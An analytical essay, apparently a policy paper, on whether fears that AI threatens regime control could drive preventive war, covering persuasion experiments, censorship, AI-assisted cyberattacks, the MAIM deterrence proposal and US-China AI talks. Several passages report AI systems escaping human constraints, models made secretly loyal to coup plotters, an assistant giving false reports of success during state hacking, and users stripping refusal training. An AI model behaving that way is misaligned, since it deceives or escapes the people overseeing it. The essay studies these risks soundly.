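If an AI's training and instructions matter more than its size, a government doesn't need the world's most advanced AI to spread propaganda. Destroying the leading country's data centres would therefore do little to protect a ruler from such propaganda.

Experiments like these pay people to argue about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave registered voters in three American states four weeks to get used to a new chatbot, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone,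 whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the stealth persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21.

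After five weeks, only a third of the stealth chatbot's users had come across the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions, which raised the share to 60 per cent. If the whole effect came from that 60 per cent, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks therefore seem to persuade less than a full argument, even among people who encounter them.

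A foreign government would also have more trouble reaching people than Velez and colleagues, who paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week with their chatbot. China, for example, blocks the main American chatbots. The study also tested opinions about an economic policy, and loyalty to a government may be harder to change. But it didn't cover fake videos or thousands of automated accounts posting at once, which can reach people who never open a chatbot.

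### Getting around censorship

People can get banned information from a language model despite censorship, because they can copy the model and run it offline. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, but published the model for anyone to modify. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a retrained version that would discuss about 300 of those subjects. Someone with a smaller model of this kind on a laptop could ask about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 without sending anything through the national firewall.

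People cannot use such a model to follow today's protests or organise one, and it is unclear how many would use it to read about forbidden history. Censors can also use language models, which can recognise indirect complaints that a keyword filter may miss. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 examples for a Chinese system that uses a language model to flag sensitive writing, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty.

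Attacking a rival would not solve the censor's problem, because Chinese companies publish many of the most capable models that anyone can download. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made one of the two models in the study by Velez and colleagues.

### Cyberattacks on the machinery of government

A government needs working computers to pay its police, identify suspects and keep the electricity on. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers broke into only a few of their targets, and the model's output sometimes included made-up passwords or false reports of success.

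That campaign was espionage. Iran has experienced more disruptive attacks, though nobody has shown that they depended on AI. In December 2023 a hacking group widely linked to Israel shut down about 70 per cent of Iran's petrol stations. In June 2025 the same group attacked Bank Sepah, which serves the armed forces. Neither attack led to protests against the government. A well-timed attack might do more harm, for example by stopping soldiers' pay during an uprising, but the government could pay them in cash or restore the system from a backup.

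This danger is closer than the earlier ones to an ordinary shift in military power, because hackers who can get into police computers may also be able to get into the army's. It could therefore create a preventive motive even under Levy's narrow definition.

### Coercion and "trampling"

A state with a decisive strategic advantage could threaten a foreign ruler directly. In Situational Awareness (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines superintelligence producing drone swarms that threaten "instant death for every opposing leader, official, and their families". Fearon's objections about factories, testing and countermeasures apply to this forecast.

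In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "trampling" for the most extreme case, in which a state uses a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival. They think such an advantage may not be technically possible, but argue that a government that feared trampling might attack first, judging it worth the risk of nuclear war.

Iran survived the strikes that killed Ali Khamenei, so they did not amount to trampling, but the prospect of his country surviving would have done little to reassure him. China's leaders also have little reason to treat their country's survival as separate from their own, because China's official definition of political security centres on Communist Party rule.

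The difference can greatly affect how much risk a leader will accept. As in the earlier calculation, suppose that a government values a future without a dominant rival at 10 and nuclear war at zero, and thinks an attack would succeed half the time. It sees a 5 per cent chance that a dominant rival would destroy the country and a 35 per cent chance that the rival would only replace its rulers. A leader who cared only about the country's survival would attack if the risk of nuclear war were below about 3 per cent. One who thought losing office was as bad as the country's destruction would accept a risk of up to 25 per cent. An American promise to let China survive as a country would do little to reassure the second leader.

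### What governments say

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. The Chinese finance site 金融界 printed long extracts in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). Chen begins with political security, warning that "hostile forces" could cheaply produce fake videos, rumours and automated posts to stir up conflict in China. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) quotes him as saying this could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security".

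His second risk is cyberattack, where he names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. He then lists espionage, foreign control of key technology, disruption to social order and, last, the changing nature of war. The order may partly reflect his ministry's responsibility for political security, but it matches the priorities of China's 2025 white paper. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, similarly concludes that the Party worries mainly about AI's effect on its control of politics. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that Chen doesn't mention human extinction, which American AI companies were discussing that week.

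An essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, did raise that danger two months later. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026) warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop its own goals during an intelligence explosion and even threaten human survival. The essay also mentions faked recordings of politicians and automated attacks on city water and power systems, but never uses the term "political security". It calls for countries to build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.

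The two essays describe different dangers. One is hostile propaganda, which would come from an enemy China could identify. The other is AI that escapes control, which China's own laboratories could cause, and attacking the United States would not make those laboratories safer.

Russian and Iranian officials have long treated foreign information technology as a political danger. In its 2016 information security doctrine, the Russian government accused foreign intelligence services of using information to destabilise other countries from within, and said foreign influence was eroding young Russians' traditional values. At an AI conference in 2023, Vladimir Putin called the dominance of foreign AI in Russia unacceptable and dangerous, arguing that systems trained on Western data could ignore Russian culture. During Iran's war with Israel in June 2025, Iranian state television urged people to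 delete the American messaging app WhatsApp, alleging without evidence that it passed their data to Israel, which WhatsApp denied. Iran also cut most of its population off from the global internet.

These statements are good evidence that the governments were worried, but they do not show that any of them considered responding with force. Chen called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also wants China to keep developing AI, and in a passage translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026*, he calls for it to be a "strategic industry" and for China to mobilise resources nationwide. Russia has promoted its own software and Iran has relied on blocking, and all of these measures are much cheaper than war.

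The public silence of Chinese officials is only weak evidence that nobody has discussed such an attack, because a government planning one would not announce it. Historians know what Moltke wanted before 1914 from diaries and letters that became public much later. The most open recent discussion of force came from Washington, in the CNAS study, but the danger it addressed was that China might reach AGI first, not that Chinese AI might bring down the American government.

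### AI that keeps rulers in power

The same technology may protect rulers from their own people. Aschenbrenner expects a dictator with superintelligence to have robot police, near-perfect lie detectors and an army that never disobeys, and so to no longer fear a coup or a popular revolt. Dario Amodei, quoted in Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome*, similarly thinks machines could free rulers from depending on people, who sometimes refuse orders. Drexler made this argument earlier.

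Evidence from much simpler AI points in the same direction. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman compared different parts of China and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. The study covers local protests in a country with a strong police force, so it does not show that cameras could stop a revolution.

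Rulers may also be best placed to use AI persuasion. According to Chen, more than 500 million people in China use AI products. If the 1-point effect of stealth persuasion is real and applies there too, it would amount to about five million people. The Chinese government regulates the companies that run these products, so it is much better placed than the American government to exploit the effect.

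But rulers may also have reason to fear AI made in their own country. A Chinese technical standard of 2024 requires companies to keep a list of questions that their chatbots should refuse, and to test that the chatbots refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The standard applies to Chinese as well as foreign products, and the risks that companies must check for include subversion and undermining the socialist system. In *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理*, a Chinese academic article on AI and political security, 张 and 徐 argue that AI can help the government to monitor problems and make decisions, but may also distance some users from the official ideology and weaken support for the political system. They recommend stronger human checks on what algorithms show people.

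Officials could also turn AI against the ruler they serve. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group might seize power if it had exclusive access to the most capable systems or had secretly made them loyal to it. Today a plotter has to win over many officers, any of whom might inform on him. If machines did the officers' work, he might need only the few people who control the machines. No historical case supports this argument, but Goemans finds that most leaders who lose power irregularly are exiled, jailed or killed, which explains why a dictator would take the argument seriously.

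These possibilities change the calculation for the ruler who faced a 20 per cent yearly risk of overthrow because of a neighbour's propaganda. He preferred war if he had more than a 36 per cent chance of surviving it in office. If AI surveillance halves the yearly risk, that threshold rises to 53 per cent. If his own AI also creates a 5 per cent yearly risk of a coup, he is less secure than with surveillance alone, but the threshold rises to 63 per cent because even a victorious war would leave the coup risk in place. Fear of his own AI can therefore make a ruler less willing to attack another country.

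### Fears for democracy in the United States

Some Americans describe Chinese AI as a danger to democracy. Aschenbrenner writes that the AI race will determine whether "freedom and democracy can survive for the next century and beyond". Senator Ted Cruz warned that if China wins, "AI will be a tool for global surveillance and control".

Panickssery finds three fears behind such statements: that China might overthrow the American government, that it might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, and that it might make its own regime so secure that the United States could no longer topple it. Only the first would be a threat to control at home in the sense used for China. Chinese leaders fear that the United States could topple them, and the more openly Americans discuss the third fear, the more reason Chinese leaders have for their own.

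Panickssery considers the first fear unfounded. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and spends 1.7 per cent of its national income on the military. The United States has more than 700 foreign bases and spends 3.4 per cent. But he goes too far when he suggests that China has never covertly tried to overthrow a foreign government, because Mao's government armed communist rebels in Burma. He acknowledges that a country may become more aggressive once it has the power, as the United States did after 1895.

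American politicians have less personal reason than a dictator to fight over foreign propaganda, but Congress still treats foreign control of information as a security problem. In 2024 it passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app's American business or face a ban, partly because members feared that the Chinese government could manipulate what users saw. Like the Chinese and Russian measures, this was a domestic restriction, not an act of force. Americans also worry about the effects of their own AI, and CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's impact on society so that the country stays united.

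### From AI to an attack

For a regime threat from AI to cause a preventive attack, several things would have to be true. The evidence for them varies widely.

| Link | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI can change political opinions | Large experiments show big effects from open conversations and very small ones from stealth | Good, though mostly from volunteers |
| A foreign state could use AI to bring a government down | Hackers have disrupted services, but no known case of AI bringing down a government | Conjecture |
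| Rulers fear that AI will weaken their control | Chen's essay, China's rules for chatbots and Putin's remarks | Good |
| They see a rival's lead as the cause | Chen names American models as a cyber danger, but China also restricts its own chatbots | Mixed |
| They consider attacking for this reason | No public evidence | Conjecture |
| An attack would remove the danger | Persuasion needs no leading model, and anyone can copy published ones | Doubtful, except perhaps against coercion |

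Coercion by a state with a decisive advantage is the most speculative of the dangers, but it gives a ruler the strongest reason to attack. It would threaten him personally, might come from a single rival, and would depend on a lead that an attack could delay. The rival's advantage would also be a large shift in military power, so the ordinary theory of preventive war would apply even if the ruler's hold on power were safe. Fear of losing power would make him willing to accept greater risks.

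## Ways to reduce the incentive to attack

Even a ruler who would risk war to keep power has less reason to attack if his rival's lead will be small, if he can see how close the rival is to gaining it, if he trusts the rival not to use it against him, or if an attack would do him too much harm. Most proposals for preventing an attack address one or two of these conditions.

| Part of the problem | What governments could do | Main difficulty |
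|---|---|---|
| Size of the power shift | Limit the most advanced AI, build it together, slow it down, or threaten to sabotage it | Each government must believe that its rivals have no secret project |
| Visibility of the shift | Allow inspections and warn each other of accidents | Inspectors may learn secrets worth stealing |
| The rival's intentions | Make promises that are costly to break | A dominant state may no longer care about the cost |
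| Cost of attacking | Bury data centres or promise retaliation | The same protection shelters a dangerous project |

Some of these measures conflict. Burying a data centre makes it harder to attack, but one widely debated proposal depends on data centres remaining easy to attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished. If every leading state expects this, none has much reason to start such a project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists, although governments have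 not yet recognised it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* focuses most on deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely, because it could lead to an intelligence explosion. The paper's example is 10,000 copies of a system that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed.

A worried government could respond in steps:

1. It spies on the rival's laboratories, for example by reading researchers' messages.
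2. It sabotages the project covertly. Hackers or blackmailed employees might corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often.
3. It openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. It attacks the data centres or power plants physically.
5. It widens the conflict, perhaps by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Every step after the first is a preventive attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by moving it underground. Building there would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The state would struggle to cool the site or add chips later, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

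Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to stay stable without help. They recommend that governments agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1972 treaty to limit missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to retaliation. (The United States left the treaty in 2002.) Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that each side know the other's steps in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They want states to build large data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from extremists, and improve their cyber weapons so that they need not use missiles.

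Rival states also need to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections modelled on the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over other members' territory. An AI inspector might examine a rival's code and report only whether the site was obeying the rules. The two sides could also build a joint off-switch. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for such arrangements.

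### Objections to MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) replies to several critics. Jason Ross Arnold argued that rivals cannot see each other's AI development well and that sudden advances could surprise them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND worried that poor intelligence would lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but say that any race for superintelligence would create them, and that MAIM at least proposes inspections.

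The MAIM proposal is only partly convincing. Inspections would help, but it also asks governments to develop cheaper and less visible ways to attack. In Debs and Monteiro's model of secret weapons programmes, a state that would lose little by attacking does so on weaker suspicion. If governments build the cyber weapons first and agree on inspections much later, MAIM could lead to more mistaken attacks.

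David Abecassis objected that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years, and that inspections could support earlier limits with a wider margin of safety. They also argue that a threat doesn't need a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja concede, however, that "AGI" is too vague to be a threshold.

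The comparison with cyberattacks overlooks how hard it can be to tell whether a line has been crossed. If somebody shut down the American power grid, both governments would know. But a company can automate its research gradually, so its government might sincerely believe the line had not been crossed when a rival government thought it had.

Rehman and Abecassis also doubt that sabotage would do enough damage to deter anyone. A state that races and is sabotaged loses only the project it would have given up by holding back, so it may as well try. Suppose that a project costs 1 and that success is worth 10. If sabotage destroys only the project, racing is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 per cent. A rival with an 80 per cent chance of noticing the project in time, and an 80 per cent chance of then stopping it, would succeed only 64 per cent of the time, which is too low to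 deter racing. If the rival could also impose a further loss of 8, for example through sanctions, a 50 per cent chance of sabotage would be enough. The victim can also rebuild, which reduces its loss from being caught.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state might choose slower and safer methods, or divert money from research to protection. If it rejected inspections and fortified its sites, other governments would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. But a peaceful government threatened with sabotage would also want to fortify its sites, so fortification is the kind of evidence that misleads governments in a security dilemma.

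Escalation is the most serious concern. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. They expect opinion to shift in their favour as governments understand the danger. Nuclear deterrence, they note, would have sounded absurd in 1930 but came to be accepted. Most lawyers do not yet accept that a state may use force unilaterally against a danger that is still developing, so the sabotaged state would probably feel entitled to retaliate.

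Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney pointed out that nuclear deterrence works because the victim can identify its attacker and strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a state sabotages the project itself before it succeeds, and that the victim does not need to know who was responsible. This is true when sabotage is meant to stop a project, but less so when it is meant as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, which helps hide the sabotage. But if engineers blame a faulty chip, their government will not learn that a rival objects to the project.

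MAIM might reassure a ruler about the most extreme danger, a rival powerful enough to threaten him personally. It would not stop propaganda or protect him from models that anyone can already download. Its methods could also alarm him, because foreign agents who recruit insiders and break into power stations to delay an AI project could use the same access to help overthrow his government. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

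### Why peaceful and aggressive states make the same promises

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could reassure its rivals even if it obtained a decisive strategic advantage. They define restraint as choosing not to threaten another country's survival despite having the power to do so. They argue that restraint would serve the United States, because a preventive war would harm it severely even if it won.

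American promises would be harder to trust because an advantage this large would change what the United States could gain by breaking them. The advantage might also change what American leaders want, or voters might replace those leaders with more aggressive ones.

Governments often try to show good intentions by paying a cost that a less sincere government would avoid. Patell and Guest show that this fails if the cost is sunk, meaning that the government pays it whatever it does later. Suppose a war would cost each side 4. A restrained United States would gain nothing from using its advantage against its rival, and an aggressive one would gain 10. The restrained one would pay up to 4 to avoid the war, and the aggressive one would pay up to 14, because peace would also let it collect the 10 later. The rival therefore learns nothing from seeing the United States pay. Spreading the cost over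 instalments doesn't help if the United States must pay them regardless of its behaviour.

A government can instead arrange a penalty that it will suffer only if it breaks its promise. In the example, a penalty above 10 would restrain even an aggressive United States, so its rival would not need to know which kind of government it faced. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if their country benefited. Other countries normally punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate with it later, and a dominant United States might no longer need their cooperation. A penalty expected to be 12 before the United States gains its lead might therefore turn out to be only 2 afterward.

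Patell and Guest suggest a more material penalty. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. A dominant United States might try to take the chips by force, but it would have to succeed against both the rival and the host at once. The right amount is also hard to choose, since AI could make the United States so rich that a sum that is large today would become trivial.

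### What it would take to rule out an attack

The strongest promise would make the harmful act impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build AI that could not design a disarming attack or that would refuse to help with one, whoever gave the order. Rivals who believed this would have nothing to fear from such an attack, but the guarantee would have to meet several demanding conditions:

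- The AI would have to refuse reliably. Developers cannot yet guarantee this, and users often find ways around the limits on existing models.
- Rivals would have to be able to check every advanced system they knew about. Someone with access to a model can cheaply remove its training to refuse, so a single test would not be enough.
- They would also have to be sure that no secret system existed, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States.
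- The guarantee would have to cover inventions. An AI that refused to plan an attack could still make a scientific discovery that somebody else turned into a weapon.
- It would have to apply to later models, including those that AI helped to design.

The last condition could make AI more dangerous, because people might need to change a system's goals after finding a mistake in them. Special hardware might prevent AI from developing certain abilities, but the designers of one such scheme think it may need several more years of work.

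Patell and Guest also consider weapons that could fire only after an enemy attacked. These would have to make up most of the country's arsenal, and they would need attack detection that neither side could fool. A simpler lock might disable a missile if it entered a particular country's airspace. The lock would only have to detect the missile's location, which is easier than determining who started a war.

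### Why partial reassurance may be enough

A rival can decide against war without being certain that it will be safe. It may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain that advantage, or that the United States would use it to destroy anyone. Suppose the rival's loss would be 4 from war and 12 from falling victim to a dominant United States. It attacks if it thinks the chance of becoming a victim is above one in three.

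| | Before reassurance | After reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a decisive advantage is possible | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the United States obtains it, if it is possible | 70% | 70% |
| Chance that the United States would use it against the rival | 60% | 50% |
| Overall chance of becoming a victim | 34% | 28% |
| Decision | Attack | Wait |

A rival certain of the first two points would need much more reassurance, enough to cut the third figure from 60 to below 33 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja are considering this harder case when they argue that American promises would not reassure Russia. They may be right about a government that is sure a decisive advantage is coming, but few governments seem to be sure of that.

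For the easier situation, Patell and Guest propose fairly ordinary measures. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules for their models. Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to strike first. None of these would stop a determined president, but together they might move a rival's estimate by a few percentage points. They could also backfire, since a public rule about new AI weapons might suggest that the weapons were nearly ready.

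Restraint in this sense protects countries, not rulers, so even a believable American promise would leave Chinese leaders with their fear of losing power.

### Verified limits, shared projects and slower progress

Governments could also prevent the large shift in power. Naval powers did this by treaty in 1922, but they could check compliance by counting one another's ships. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think an agreement must be backed by both inspections and a threat.

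A limit on computing power would be easier to check than a limit on what a model can do, because counting chips is easier than testing every ability. But developers can do more with the same chips as research methods improve, so the limit would have to fall over time. A government that relied on censorship and surveillance might also object to foreign inspectors entering the data centres it used for them. An automated inspector that reported only violations would be more acceptable, provided the government trusted whoever built it.

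If two rivals built the most advanced AI together, neither would obtain it first. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this idea to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under the control of an international authority. They note that policymakers have shown less interest in a joint project than in a national one. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. A joint AI project would face a similar dispute over who gave up what first. Either partner could also leave with what its scientists had learned, and countries outside the project might fear the partners as much as they would fear a single leader.

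A joint project to build superintelligence could reassure a ruler that no foreign government would have it while he did not. He would still want control over what the system told his citizens. His partners might refuse to let him use it for surveillance, and he might see this as interference.

Slower progress also reduces the incentive to attack because, in Fearon's model, a rising state can compensate its rival for a series of small shifts in power but not for one large jump. But if a company delays only the public release of a model and uses it privately to design the next one, the power shift continues and becomes harder to see. A slower release might still calm a government worried about its own population, because its censors and police would have more time to adapt.

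### The talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration, mainly because of how they were staffed.

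When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a channel to warn each other of AI incidents and promised to hold another exchange in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

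The two announcements use different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "SI incidents" and the Chinese government on "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI, so the two sides probably mean the same thing. But neither text defines "incident".

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that a week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

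Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether they discussed AI in a separate meeting. On 20 November, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

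These agreements mostly address accidents and misunderstandings. If a Chinese AI system escaped control and damaged American computers, a quick warning might persuade the United States that China had not attacked it. The rule about human involvement might keep a machine from starting a war by mistake. It would not stop a preventive war, because people have always been the ones who decided to start one.

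The United States and China have so far not agreed to limit how powerful their AI may become. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would do little to reassure a Chinese leader who feared a decisive American advantage. The published terms also leave out hostile propaganda, which came first in the list of dangers that China's minister of state security published in September.

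The talks may still be useful later. Patell and Guest argue that regular diplomacy lets governments negotiate stronger commitments and learn whether a rival believes their promises. The lapse of the Geneva channel suggests that these benefits depend on officials who stay in their posts when a president leaves.

### Making it safer to come second

RAND's proposed "AGI Rideout" strategy aims to make a country resilient enough to avoid disaster no matter who leads in AI. In nuclear planning, a force rides out an attack if it can still retaliate afterwards. A country preparing for AGI might isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, as Fearon recommends, and make sure its hospitals and power stations could keep working during a cyberattack.

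Resilience reduces the harm that a leading rival could do, so a state gains less by stopping that rival. In an earlier example, a government that valued a future under a dominant rival at 3 out of 10 would accept up to a 54 per cent risk of nuclear war to prevent that future. If resilience raised the value to 6, the government would accept a risk of up to only 25 per cent.

A government can build much of its resilience alone, without trusting anyone or knowing exactly how far its rival has advanced, which is a large advantage over inspections and promises. Resilience would also help against accidents with a country's own AI. However, it cannot protect against every invention, and some forms could frighten a rival. Better hospitals would not, but missile defences and shelters for a whole population might look like preparations to strike first and survive the response.

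For an insecure ruler, resilience might mean more surveillance, tighter censorship and a better-guarded bunker. These measures could make him safer and so less likely to attack another country, but they would harm his own citizens.

### A credible promise of non-interference

A promise to respect "sovereignty" is too vague to reassure a ruler who fears that a rival's new technology threatens his regime. A better promise would name particular acts. Two governments could agree not to arm or secretly pay each other's opponents, kill each other's leaders, disable the computers that run police forces and payrolls, or use AI to spread covert propaganda. They could not promise to stop setting an attractive example, and a democracy could not promise that its newspapers and citizens would keep quiet about a foreign dictator.

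The promise can reduce the incentive to attack without removing all the danger. The ruler in the earlier illustration faced a 20 per cent yearly risk of overthrow. If victory would only halve that risk, he needed a 68 per cent chance of surviving the war in power for attacking to be worthwhile. Suppose the half that victory would remove comes from a rival's interference. If he thinks there is an even chance that the rival will keep a promise to stop interfering, the chance of survival he needs rises to 84 per cent. If he is certain that the rival will keep the promise, he has nothing to gain from war.

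To have even limited value, a promise of restraint needs a penalty that a weaker state can still impose. Under the Anglo-Soviet agreement of 1921, for example, Britain could respond to a breach by cancelling the trade that the Soviet government wanted. A modern agreement could release benefits such as access to chips in stages and stop them after a proven breach. This would work best before either side had a decisive lead.

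Changing American law could help a little. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action within 48 hours of approving it. In extraordinary circumstances, he may tell only eight senior members of Congress, and he can renew that limit after 180 days. Patell and Guest suggest narrowing these exceptions. A foreign ruler could read the new law but not the secret reports, so he would still have to trust Congress to object.

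The American attack on Iran in February 2026 makes such trust harder to build, since Trump also urged Iranians to rise up against their government. Chinese and Russian leaders have no reason to rule out a later president doing the same to them. They may also blame foreigners for protests that began at home, or demand things no democracy could grant, such as silencing exiles. An agreement would therefore need a way to examine evidence before either side punished the other. The incident channel announced in September could perhaps be used for such complaints, if the two governments agreed that secret political interference by AI counts as an incident.
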